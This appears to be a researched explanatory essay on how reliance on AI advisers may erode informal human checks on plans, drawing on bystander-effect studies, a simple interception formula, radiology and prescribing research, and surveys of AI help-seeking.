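# How AI advice affects the informal human checks that catch errors

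## What an informal check is and how it stops an error

An informal check happens when someone with no assigned duty to review a plan learns of it by chance and catches an error in it. For example, a neighbour mentions that the road closes in winter, or a clerk thinks the quantity on an order looks odd and phones to ask. Checks like these stop a fair number of bad plans before they are carried out. A formal check is a review that a rule, contract or procedure requires, such as a second doctor's reading of an X-ray.

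People now use automated advisers for some of the planning they once asked other people about. An adviser here means any automated source of recommendations, from satellite navigation to a chatbot. A good adviser reduces the number of bad plans. But it may also mean that fewer people see a plan before its owner acts on it, in which case the remaining bad plans are less likely to be caught. It is hard to say which effect is larger without first knowing how an informal check works.

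One such check took place in Peru in 2025. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, a guide and the founder of Evolution Treks Peru, was in a country town preparing for a hike when he overheard two tourists planning to walk without a guide to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. The tourists had so far spent nearly $160 to get to a rural road near Mollepata, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. They showed Gongora Meza a screenshot that was "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives", as he told the BBC in remarks quoted in ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*. He explained that the name combined two places that had nothing to do with the description. He had been a guide for almost three decades, according to Mugglehead's *Getting AI bots to plan your next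 trip could be dangerous*, and he warned that people who follow such a fantasy can end up at 4,000 metres with no phone signal.

A travel blogger, fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, found it a bit convenient that a guide who comments on AI and tourism happened to overhear exactly this conversation, and wrote to the BBC's journalist. The journalist confirmed that the story was based on Gongora Meza's own experience and that nobody had supplied further proof. Retellings have also changed the details. In the machine-written summary of an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*, the tourists end up stranded, whereas in the other accounts the guide gets to them first. The case is a decent illustration of how an informal check works, but it isn't evidence of how often such checks work.

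fialka blames the tourists, who could have looked at a map. That's a fair criticism of them, but James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents, thought that blaming individuals leaves too much out. Reason (2000) called this the person approach and objected that it separates the unsafe act from the system around it. He pictured that system as a stack of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarizes it, a series of barriers stands between a hazard and a loss. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through when the holes in all the barriers line up.

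In Peru, the chatbot made an error and the tourists didn't catch it in their own research. Someone presumably sold them the ride, too, but no account mentions that person raising a doubt. A man who overheard the tourists caught the error.

That barrier fits Reason's picture awkwardly because nobody built it. A hospital or an airline can list its formal checks and argue about which to keep, but it has no list of the people who might overhear something. An informal check can therefore disappear as a side effect of a change made for another purpose. Informal checks are also hard to count, because a plan that someone stops over breakfast usually leaves no record. The Humantay plan left one because the guide talked to a reporter.

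### The four steps

The plan-holder is the person who has the plan and will act on it, and an onlooker is anyone else who could notice the error. For an onlooker to stop a bad plan, they have to see the plan, notice the fault, and speak up, and the plan-holder has to heed the warning. If any of these steps fails, the plan goes ahead. All four failed regularly long before there were chatbots.

An informal check depends on someone else being able to notice the plan. Gongora Meza heard the tourists because they were talking aloud, near him, in a language he understood. People who plan alone from a guidebook give nobody that chance to correct them, and neither did Dana Yao, a traveller in Japan. ChatGPT gave Yao 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down from Mount Misen. ZME Science reports that the ropeway had already closed by then, leaving Yao stuck at the top. Ropeway staff could presumably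 have corrected the time on the way up, if the subject had come up.

Noticing an error takes knowledge, often of a specific kind. Another tourist at the next table would have heard the canyon's name and thought no more about it. Only someone who knew the area well could be sure that the canyon did not exist, and that is harder than knowing that a place exists.

Even an onlooker who is right has to interrupt strangers to speak up, and may look foolish or start an argument. Inside an organisation, speaking up can also get a colleague or oneself into trouble. Reason held that people will report errors only where they share an understanding of which actions deserve blame. Strangers in a café have no such understanding. A professional guide is unusual because he or she risks little by correcting a hiker and may gain a customer.

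The last step is for the plan-holder to listen. In Minneapolis in 2020, bystanders urged a police officer to get off George Floyd's neck, and he stayed where he was. That was an act in progress rather than a plan, but it shows that noticing and speaking up achieve little if the person doesn't listen. Listening may also be the least studied of the four steps. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of those bystanders' conduct, notes that there is little research on how people intervene in real emergencies, and little understanding of why some interventions work and others fail.

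The scheme resembles a well-known one in social psychology. In the 1960s Bibb Latané and John Darley divided helping in an emergency into five steps, in which a bystander notices the event, interprets it as an emergency, takes responsibility, decides what to do and does it. A failure at any step prevents help, and EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* reports that Latané and Darley thought it perhaps surprising that bystanders ever help. Their sequence starts with an event already in front of the bystander and ends with the bystander's own act. Catching a bad plan differs at both ends, because the onlooker may never see the plan and usually can't fix it, only tell the person who can.

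### What the bystander experiments found

Latané and Darley began their work after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The newspaper story that 38 neighbours watched the murder without phoning for help was largely wrong. *Bystander apathy* notes that five witnesses testified at the trial and that none had seen any violence, only the killer kneeling or bending over Genovese. But Latané and Darley's experiments don't depend on that story, and they bear directly on whether an onlooker speaks up.

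In the best-known experiment, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone for what the student believed was a group discussion of personal problems. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and, on the next turn, began to stammer, choke and beg for help, until the sound cut out after 125 seconds. They timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure. They mainly varied how many other people the student thought were listening.

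Of the students who believed that they alone could hear the seizure, 85% had reported it by the time the voice cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. Students took an average of 52 seconds to respond when they thought they were the only listener, and 166 seconds when they thought there were four others. The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the differences are big.

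Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané concluded that they were still undecided, caught between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of overreacting. Afterwards the researchers gave the students a checklist of possible thoughts. Of the 65 who answered, 26 ticked that they didn't know exactly what was happening and 20 that they thought it must be some sort of fake. So many of them had trouble with the noticing step even though they could hear someone choking. The students also said that the presence of others hadn't affected what they did. The percentages show that it had, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they would speak up.

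Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) later tested this finding in *The Bystander-Effect* by pooling 105 effects from studies with more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other. Fischer and colleagues think danger weakens the effect because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly.

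The more serious challenge came from street camera footage. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analysed 219 public conflicts filmed in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, from mild arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 90.9% of them, and each additional person present multiplied the odds of an intervention by about 1.1. On average, about 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most victims got help even though most bystanders did nothing. A review of this newer research, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, argues that getting bystanders to intervene is not the key problem in serious emergencies. It also cites camera evidence that intervention does not depend on how dangerous the incident is, which does not fit well with the meta-analysis.

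The 90.9% is probably much too high as an estimate of how often informal checks catch bad plans. A fist fight is obvious, but two people chatting about a canyon, or a dose with a misplaced decimal point, don't look alarming. If Fischer and colleagues are right about why danger helps, onlookers should do worst with quiet errors like these. The 90.9% is also far higher than the result of an earlier study that Philpot and colleagues list, which used official case files of assaults and found bystanders trying to mediate in only 10.8% of incidents. The places and definitions differed, but Philpot and colleagues suspect that such records miss a lot of what bystanders do. Anyone who tries to count informal checks from incident reports should expect the same problem.

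### The arithmetic

The camera study and the seizure experiment differ partly because they measure different things: whether a given person helps, and whether anybody does. The same distinction matters for plans. Call each person the plan-holder deals with before acting a contact. Let v be the probability that the plan becomes visible to that contact, n the probability that someone who sees the plan notices the fault, s the probability that someone who has noticed says so, and h the probability that the plan-holder heeds what they say. The probability that one contact stops a bad plan is then

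p = v × n × s × h

Each factor takes the earlier steps as given, so multiplying them needs no further assumption. With k contacts who act independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The interception rate, meaning the share of bad plans that someone stops before they do harm, is whatever remains:

c = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a fraction e of all plans are bad, the fraction that end in harm is e × (1 − c).

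Suppose, as an invented example, that v = 0.8, n = 0.5, s = 0.5 and h = 0.75. Although each value is at least 0.5, their product is only 0.15, so a single contact lets 85% of bad plans through. Four contacts stop about 48% of them. If one plan in ten is bad to begin with, about 5.2% of all plans end badly after four contacts.

Now suppose the plan-holder consults an adviser instead of asking around, and three of the four contacts drop away. The remaining contact stops 15% of bad plans. To leave the plan-holder no worse off, the adviser has to cut the rate of bad plans from 10% to about 6.1%. In general, each lost contact multiplies the highest acceptable rate of bad plans by (1 − p), where p is the share of bad plans that each contact stops. The better the contacts were at stopping bad plans, the more the adviser has to reduce that rate. The table keeps the invented 10% starting rate and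 varies only p.

| Chance that one contact stops a bad plan (p) | Share of bad plans that four contacts stop | Plans that end badly with four contacts | Error rate at which an adviser with one contact left breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.15 | 48% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.40 | 87% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

In the top row, informal checks hardly matter, and almost any improvement in the plans is worth losing them. In the bottom row, the adviser has to eliminate nearly four in five bad plans just to keep errors from increasing. For someone who never had anyone to ask, k was already zero, so any reduction in e is a gain with no checks lost. The bystander literature contains no measurements of p for everyday plans, so people who disagree about whether AI advice erodes informal checks may have different rows in mind.

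The value of c can fall even when the number of onlookers stays the same. If all four contacts in the example remain but each of the four steps becomes a fifth less likely, p drops from 0.15 to about 0.06. The plan would come up a little less often, people would recognise the fault a little less often, and so on, with each change too small to spot by itself. Together, the four contacts would then stop about 22% of bad plans instead of 48%, a loss of more than half of the protection, and 7.8% of all plans would end badly.

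The formula omits the harm done when an onlooker is wrong and talks someone out of a good plan. It also treats harm as all or nothing, but the tourists in Peru were already out nearly $160 when the guide reached them.

### Why independence matters

The least safe assumption in the formula is that contacts act independently. The seizure experiment shows one way it can fail. In a footnote, Darley and Latané give the same formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of observers and P is the chance that each of them helps, given how many others that person thinks are there. With their figures for the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of help is 85% with one listener at 85%, 86% with two at 62% each, and 84% with five at 31% each. Four extra people added nothing, because each person's willingness to help fell about as fast as the number of people rose. In the first minute, the victim was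 worse off with five listeners than with one. A plan emailed to forty colleagues may have no more protection than a plan that one of them reads with care.

Contacts can also share a blind spot. In the example, n = 0.5 could mean that every onlooker has an even chance of spotting every fault, or that half of all bad plans have a fault anyone would recognise and the other half have one that nobody around would. In the second case, four contacts stop 38% of bad plans instead of 48%, and no number of contacts can stop more than 50%. The tourists in Peru could have shown their itinerary to a whole hostel of first-time visitors without discovering the error, because they needed someone whose knowledge came from somewhere else. Asking a second AI model has the same problem if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

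A plan-holder who listens to nobody has a similar effect on h, since the fourth warning is no more likely to work than the first. Real interception rates are probably lower than the formula gives for the same average p.

An adviser can change e and c at the same time, and you can't infer one from the other. In the invented example, 5.2% of plans end badly before the adviser arrives, and one contact is left afterwards. If the adviser cuts the rate of bad plans from 10% to 4%, the share that end badly falls to 3.4%, and the plan-holder is better off despite the lost conversations. If the adviser cuts the rate only to 8%, the share that end badly rises to 6.8%, although someone who compared only the rates of bad plans before and after would think the adviser had helped.

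## Asking the machine instead of a person

When a hiker asks a hotel clerk what time the bus leaves for the trailhead, the clerk also learns where the hiker is going. If a landslide has closed the trail, the clerk can mention it even though the hiker only asked about the bus. A hiker who asks a chatbot may get the time sooner, but nobody else learns about the hike. Asking questions is one of the main ways people reveal their plans to others who might spot a problem, so people who stop asking also lose that check, usually without noticing.

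The bus question reveals the hiker's destination, while a request to look over the whole itinerary reveals nearly the entire plan. People also tend to ask questions in return. A clerk who asks why the hiker is going there, perhaps out of nosiness, will learn more of the plan than the original question revealed.

Still, asking a person for help has drawbacks, which workplace researchers call the help-seeker's dilemma. As Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, people who ask have to admit they can't manage alone, may look less competent, take up someone else's time and may feel indebted to that person. In hospitals, where the stakes are higher, junior doctors may hesitate to seek help because the supervisors who could give it also evaluate them, according to *Exploring Junior Residents’ Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*.

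An AI adviser removes most of these drawbacks of asking a person, because it is available at any hour and doesn't write anyone's evaluation. In ELMO Software's 2026 survey of 1,068 Australian employees, the main reasons for using AI were speed (57%), convenience (44%) and better answers (44%), according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* Chow and colleagues also cite a study in which people helped by AI felt more autonomous and less indebted than people helped by colleagues, and so sought more help from AI later.

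Some of the difficulty of asking a person is imaginary, though. Commuters in Chicago predicted that fewer than half of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk to them, but when researchers had commuters try it, nobody reported being snubbed. People who overestimate the difficulty of asking will turn to a machine more often than they need to.

### Finding a building with a phone

*Digitally connected, socially disconnected* (Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn, 2017) mentions the Chicago result and tests what happens to conversations when people can look things up. In two experiments at the University of British Columbia, with 92 and 182 students, each student had to find an unfamiliar campus building about ten minutes' walk away. The researchers randomly assigned some to use their smartphones and others to leave their phones in the lab. Everyone was free to ask passers-by, follow signs or wander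 around.

In both experiments, more than 80% of the students with phones spoke to nobody on the way, compared with fewer than 10% of those without. On average, students talked to about 0.3 people with a phone and 2.3 without. In the formula from the previous section, k fell by about two contacts per trip.

The phones also worked better than passers-by on this task. In the second experiment, students with phones took 12.3 minutes on average to find the building, and those without took 16.4. All the students with phones found it, but eleven of those without (12%) never did. In the first experiment, two students with phones and five without failed. The students without phones failed in both experiments despite any correction from passers-by.

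It was an easy task for an adviser, however. The building existed and the route was safe, so the worst mistake a passer-by could have corrected was a wrong turn. Kushlev and colleagues limit their conclusions to concrete information like this, in places where other people are around and willing to help. The students with phones were also told to use them, so the 80% doesn't show how many would have done so by choice.

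### When doctors stopped visiting the X-ray department

Doctors lost many of their conversations with radiologists well before chatbots, because of a technology that gave no advice. When X-rays were on film, doctors who wanted to see one normally went to the radiology department, where they met a radiologist. Then hospitals began to store images digitally in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and doctors could open them on a computer elsewhere.

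After the Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center switched to filmless radiology, in-person consultations with radiologists fell by 82% for general radiography and by 44% for cross-sectional imaging, which includes CT scans. Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists*, report that this happened even though the number of imaging studies rose. They attribute the drop mainly to convenience, since doctors could now see current and earlier images without a trip. That helps patients who need a quick decision. The smaller drop for cross-sectional imaging may mean that doctors felt less sure of reading those images by themselves, but that's a guess.

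Reiner and colleagues counted consultations but did not report error rates, so their study doesn't show whether more patients got a wrong diagnosis. They also expected communication to move to electronic channels, so some of the missing conversations may have continued by phone or message. The 82% drop is still good evidence that convenience can greatly reduce in-person visits.

Allison Tillack, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, later studied what the visits had involved. Her team watched radiologists and specialists at work for three months and interviewed ten radiologists and five specialists. According to Ridley's *Fostering radiologist-clinician relationships in the age of PACS*, all the radiologists believed they saw much less of their colleagues than before. They thought they were less likely to have the relevant facts about a patient, and they found it harder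 to suggest alternative tests.

The specialists had come to trust their own reading of images and often skipped the radiologist's written report unless the image looked unusual or ambiguous. This weakened a formal check as well, since the hospital was still paying for reports that specialists often didn't read. The sample was small and much of the evidence relies on people's memories of earlier practice, but the radiologists all gave the same account.

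A later study suggests that a face-to-face conversation can add to a written report. Dickerson and colleagues had radiologists and surgeons review 100 patients together, although each patient already had a finished written report. The radiologists could ask about the patient's history and how the surgeons planned to use the images. AuntMinnie's *Can we talk?* reports that the surgeons changed their treatment plans in 43 of the 100 cases. In 11 cases, the radiologist's new reading also differed seriously from the written report.

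The researchers had arranged these meetings, so they count as a formal check, and a changed plan isn't always a better one. The 43% is also a share of all plans, so it doesn't measure the share of bad plans that the meetings caught. But if casual visits to the reading room had even a fraction of this effect, Baltimore gave up something valuable when the visits stopped.

### An experiment with AI and colleagues

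Chow and colleagues tested directly whether people who have used AI on a task are less inclined to consult a colleague about it afterwards. They recruited 248 American knowledge workers online and asked them to imagine an office job with a presentation due that day. Each participant read ten short scenarios. In eight, the participant had used an AI tool for part of the work, and in the other two, they had done it without AI. Each scenario also named a colleague of similar standing. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, whether they would value, seek and use that colleague's feedback on the task. The help-seeking score was the average of the three ratings.

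Across 2,444 ratings, the score was 0.24 points lower when the participant had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by proofing (0.26), which meant getting feedback on the work itself. The drops for finding information (0.12) and reassurance (0.17) were too small to distinguish from chance. One participant said colleagues' help was still welcome, adding, "I would, however, need it less".

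These drops are small. Average scores stayed between about 3.5 and 4, so most people still leaned towards asking. But judging by these scores, AI use discourages the requests that show colleagues the most, and that matters more than the size of the drops. A colleague who proofreads a proposal sees almost the whole plan, and one who helps brainstorm sees it before anyone has committed money to it. A colleague who only supplies a fact may see very little.

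The researchers also varied how the participant had used the AI. It made no significant difference whether the AI had assisted or had done the whole task, nor whether it had access to the company's own documents. Privacy did matter. Scores were 0.31 points lower when the participant had used AI privately than when colleagues could see the exchange in a shared workspace. Half of the AI scenarios were private and half shared, so a rough subtraction puts private use about 0.4 points below working without AI, and shared use only about 0.1 below. Private use is still the usual way to work with these tools, so the headline figure of 0.24 probably understates the drop for ordinary use. One participant said that asking for help after working alone with AI "felt more vulnerable and like more of an imposition". (Shared workspaces have problems of their own, which come up later as a question of deployment.)

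The experiment measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations. Office workers may misjudge themselves, as the students in the seizure experiment did, and nobody knows how many real conversations 0.24 points represents. Chow and colleagues also admitted only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so the results may not apply to sceptics. The score also combines two of the four steps, making a plan visible by seeking feedback and heeding that feedback by using it, so a drop in the average could come from either.

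### What workers report

Surveys of workers point the same way, though they are weaker evidence of cause. The intelligence-testing company MyIQ surveyed more than 22,000 employees in June and July 2026. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of those who regularly use AI now take questions to a chatbot that they would once have asked a colleague. Fifty-nine percent said they ask colleagues for second opinions less often than before. The second figure is more worrying because a second opinion is close to what an informal check needs. MyIQ cautions that its survey doesn't show that AI use weakens relationships at work.

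*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a better sample, a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting addresses. Of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Handing over a task shows someone the plan, just as asking a question does. A contractor analysing sales figures, for example, may well wonder why March is missing.

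Colleagues can also tell a person with a plan to ask AI instead. In a poll for CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 23% of workers who use AI, and 34% of those who use it daily, had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. Half of those who had done so wanted the colleague to become more self-sufficient, and 44% wanted to save time and avoid interruptions. Those are sensible reasons, but a person who redirects the question also declines to look at the plan.

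In the same poll, however, only 6% of AI users said they go to AI first when they meet a task, while 58% said they try to work it out alone first. These figures and MyIQ's 74% can both be true because the questions differ. Someone can try a task alone, then ask a chatbot instead of the colleague they used to ask. In ELMO's Australian survey, 42% of employees still went to a manager or colleague first.

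The most detailed account comes from Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude. It surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Employees now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues, and one estimated that they took 80 to 90% of their questions to it. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but added that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said the way their teams worked together hadn't changed. The answers weren't anonymous, and keen users of Claude may have been more likely to respond.

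The employee with the 80 to 90% estimate also said they asked far more questions than before, so the number reaching colleagues may have fallen by much less than that. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty, of which 85% go to a chatbot. The colleagues still get seven or eight, about a quarter fewer than before. Many questions that people put to a chatbot would never have reached a person, because the asker would have been too embarrassed or given up.

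Engineers at Anthropic used to take questions about code to the person who wrote it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* now advises them to ask Claude instead, since Claude helps write all the changes anyway. The company also seems to think something has been lost, as Fortune (2026) reports that it has started hackathons and pair-programming lunches partly to make sure engineers still interact.

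However, when the design firm Gensler surveyed more than 16,400 office workers in 16 countries, the heaviest AI users reported more interaction with colleagues, according to Meadowlands Media's *Survey*. People with sociable jobs may use more AI, and Gensler has an interest in the result because it designs offices. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that time spent with a chatbot always replaces time with colleagues.

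### Doctors and chatbots

Doctors have traditionally sought informal second opinions by stopping a colleague in the corridor. Many now open OpenEvidence, a chatbot for medical questions. According to company figures in a June 2026 Miami Herald story, more than half of American physicians use it regularly, and they sent it 30 million questions and consultations in a single month, nearly double the number six months earlier. The story describes doctors using it to talk through ideas. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, which reposts NBC News reporting, calls it an AI-era equivalent of consulting a colleague.

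German trainees in general practice gave a similar account in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study. They typically listed possible diagnoses themselves and then checked the list against a chatbot. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Several used a chatbot as an easy source of reassurance or consultation.

None of this measures how many corridor conversations doctors have given up. Some of the 30 million exchanges must replace textbook searches, or answer questions that a tired junior doctor would have kept to themselves at night, and these remove no informal checks. Others surely replace a conversation with a colleague, who might have known the patient or asked about a drug that the doctor had forgotten to mention. A before-and-after count of such conversations, like the one in Baltimore, would show how many have been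 lost.

### The man who gave up chloride

A 60-year-old man consulted a chatbot about a change to his diet but, as far as anyone knows, told nobody about it until it had made him ill. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) can do. The literature he found dealt only with cutting down on sodium, so he decided to try cutting out chloride.

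After consulting ChatGPT, a man bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. Within a day of being admitted to hospital, he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Doctors worked out the cause with help from poison-control specialists. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

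His doctors never saw the chat log, so nobody can say what ChatGPT told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presumed a medical professional would ask. That version is now years out of date, but the exchange still shows that a question may not reveal its purpose. Bromide can replace chloride for some uses, such as cleaning, so the danger is apparent only to someone who knows that the asker intends to eat it.

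The man could have asked a doctor or dietitian, and according to the case report, it is highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide. A shop assistant might have wondered why he wanted sodium bromide for the kitchen, but he bought it online. Friends or relatives at his table might have asked what was in the salt shaker. The case report mentions nobody who knew about the experiment while it was going on.

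It's less clear that the chatbot displaced any of these people. The man had studied nutrition in college, distilled his own water and kept to a very restrictive diet. At the emergency department, he didn't at first mention any supplements to the doctors treating him. Someone like that might have asked nobody in 2005 either, and found a table of chemical substitutes on a website. In that case, ChatGPT gave him a bad answer but didn't replace anyone he would have asked. When Live Science asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

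### Fewer trivial questions

Fewer questions between colleagues might be welcome. Colleagues complain about interruptions, and management researchers use the term "collaborative overload" for the exhaustion that constant requests for help can cause. If a chatbot takes the trivial questions, people should have more patience for the serious ones. An engineer at Anthropic said that Claude had cut their dependence on the team by 80%, but that the last 20% was crucial and still went to colleagues.

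The person with the plan decides which questions are trivial, and someone with a bad plan is poorly placed to judge. The tourists in Peru would probably have considered the way to their canyon a routine question. The specialists Tillack studied made a similar judgment when they read the radiologist's report only if an image looked odd to them, so they would miss a problem that only a radiologist would notice.

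The experiment by Chow and colleagues also fits poorly with the hope that people hand only routine matters to AI. If they did, help-seeking from colleagues should have dropped most for finding information, but it dropped least there. It dropped less for reassurance than for brainstorming and proofing, which gives some support to the idea that people keep the conversations where a colleague matters most to them, though these are also the conversations in which they want someone to agree.

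The value of the trivial questions depends on how often they expose a bad plan by accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone with a plan asks ten colleagues one question each, and that the colleagues act independently. Eight questions are trivial, and each gives a 2% chance that the colleague stops the plan if it is bad. Two are serious, with a 15% chance each. Together the ten colleagues stop about 39% of bad plans. If the eight trivial questions go to a chatbot, the remaining two colleagues stop about 28%. To make up the difference, they would have to raise their chance from 15% to about 22% each, which seems possible for people with fewer interruptions. If each trivial question carried a 5% chance, they would have to roughly double their chance, to about 31% each.

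## Clerks, nurses and pharmacists who caught errors in passing

A plan can also reach people whose job is to process it, even if nobody wants their opinion. A hospital clerk who copies out a doctor's order has to read it first, and may notice that the patient had the same test yesterday. If the clerk's job description lists only the copying, and not the questions the clerk asks about orders, a manager considering replacing the clerk with software will compare the software only with the copying.

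Checks by hospital staff can be hard to classify as formal or informal. A pharmacist has a duty to check prescriptions, and a nurse is supposed to check a drug against the patient's chart before giving it, so formal checks account for many of the errors they catch. A nurse who phones a doctor because a dose looks too big is closer to making an informal check, since nobody assigned the nurse to review the doctor's judgement. Clerks and receptionists usually have no duty to review anything medical.

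### What nurses and pharmacists caught in Boston

In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues counted drug errors that staff caught on 11 units of two Boston hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about drug errors and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession interviewed the people involved and promised that nothing they said would lead to discipline. The researchers found 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have, and staff had intercepted 91 of them (27%).

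| Stage at which the error occurred | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses caught 55 of the doctors' 63 intercepted errors, and pharmacists caught the other eight. Across all stages, nurses made 86% of the interceptions.

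Nobody else handles a drug once the nurse has it, and staff caught almost none of the errors that happened at that point. Part of the difference from ordering errors could come from the kind of error, because a wrongly set pump may be harder to spot than a wrong number on an order sheet. But the gap is just as wide for wrong doses alone. Staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, but only two of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug. This is about the closest the hospital evidence comes to showing how often errors are caught when nobody handles the drug afterward.

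The 48% for doctors' orders is still a rough figure. The count may have missed errors that a nurse fixed with a quick word and then forgot, so the true rate could be higher. It may also have missed errors that reached the patient but did no harm and left no trace, and including those would lower the rate.

Even when nurses and pharmacists noticed an order that looked wrong, they sometimes couldn't find out which doctor had written it. Some doctors rebuffed questions, and many nurses and pharmacists either didn't know the procedure for such disputes or didn't think it worked.

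Leape and colleagues wanted fewer errors to begin with, and didn't conclude that hospitals should preserve these catches. They thought that better information systems could reduce the failures behind 78% of the errors they found. The clerks who might query an order could also introduce an error when copying it. Unit secretaries without medical training copied orders from handwriting that was often illegible, and Leape and colleagues attribute 29 errors to this copying.

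### What receptionists caught in British surgeries

Receptionists in British general practice do a similar job with repeat prescriptions, which patients get without seeing a doctor each time. These make up as much as three-quarters of the drugs these practices prescribe. According to Grant, Mesman and Guthrie, in *Spatio-temporal elements of articulation work in the achievement of repeat prescribing safety*, reception staff without clinical training typically issue them, and a clinician reauthorises them only from time to time.

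*Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing* (Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2011) describes this work. Two researchers spent 395 hours in four urban practices, where they observed 56 receptionists and administrators and 25 doctors. Software had already automated part of the process. It worked smoothly when a patient asked for a drug on their list, at the listed dose and on the expected date. More than half the requests the researchers observed didn't fit that pattern.

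The receptionists dealt with these exceptions using knowledge the software didn't have. Some looked up when a patient on blood-pressure drugs had last had a reading and whether it was acceptable. Some decided whether a patient on antidepressants ought to see a doctor. They did this partly because they believed doctors signed prescriptions without checking them properly. The doctors often didn't know about this work, and it didn't appear in any policy document.

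One exchange at Clover resembles the conversation in Peru. A patient phoned to ask for more co-codamol, a painkiller that contains an opioid, and the clerk saw an on-screen note that the patient might be using too much. The clerk said she would ask the doctor. An administrator at a nearby desk overheard the call while working on other patients' records. She told the clerk to check first for a letter from the out-of-hours service, because the patient had made an urgent request there at the weekend. The clerk found no letter, decided that nobody had scanned it in yet, and left herself a note to look again later. The administrator knew the electronic record was incomplete only because she happened to be sitting there. *Receptionist input* doesn't report whether the patient was taking too much.

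The researchers wanted to understand the work, and they also didn't count how many harmful prescriptions the receptionists stopped. Four practices that agree to have observers around for months may not be typical. The researchers also saw receptionists dismiss warnings. At Beech, staff bypassed the overuse warning unless it showed use above 175% of the prescribed amount. At Elm, the software warned that a patient was taking too little olanzapine, an antipsychotic. A receptionist typed "aware" and explained that they didn't do anything about under-use, although stopping an antipsychotic can bring on a relapse.

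Speaking up was hard for some of them too. A clerk at Clover had learned on a course that addictive drugs shouldn't generally be on the repeat list. She often saw them there, but didn't feel able to tell the doctors. At Elm, where the doctors rarely passed through reception and some disliked questions, receptionists stuck notes reading "OK to give?" on prescriptions. The notes didn't show what a receptionist might have looked into beforehand. At Beech, the doctors walked through reception on their way to their rooms, and staff asked them directly.

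The doctors' trade magazine Pulse quotes an editorial by Tony Avery, a professor of primary care at the University of Nottingham, who thought it reasonable to encourage well-trained receptionists to use their initiative, within limits. That seems right, but a practice can't train its receptionists for this work or set limits on it until it knows they are doing it.

### One order on paper and on a screen

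Computerized order entry is hospital software in which doctors enter orders directly, without a clerk or nurse passing them on. The easiest way to see its effect on informal checks is to follow a single order. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, divides the process into ordering a drug, transcribing the order, dispensing the drug and giving it to the patient. *The anatomy of decision support during inpatient care provider order entry (CPOE)* (Miller, Waitman and colleagues, 2005) describes the ordering stage in more detail, based on a decade of experience at Vanderbilt University's hospital.

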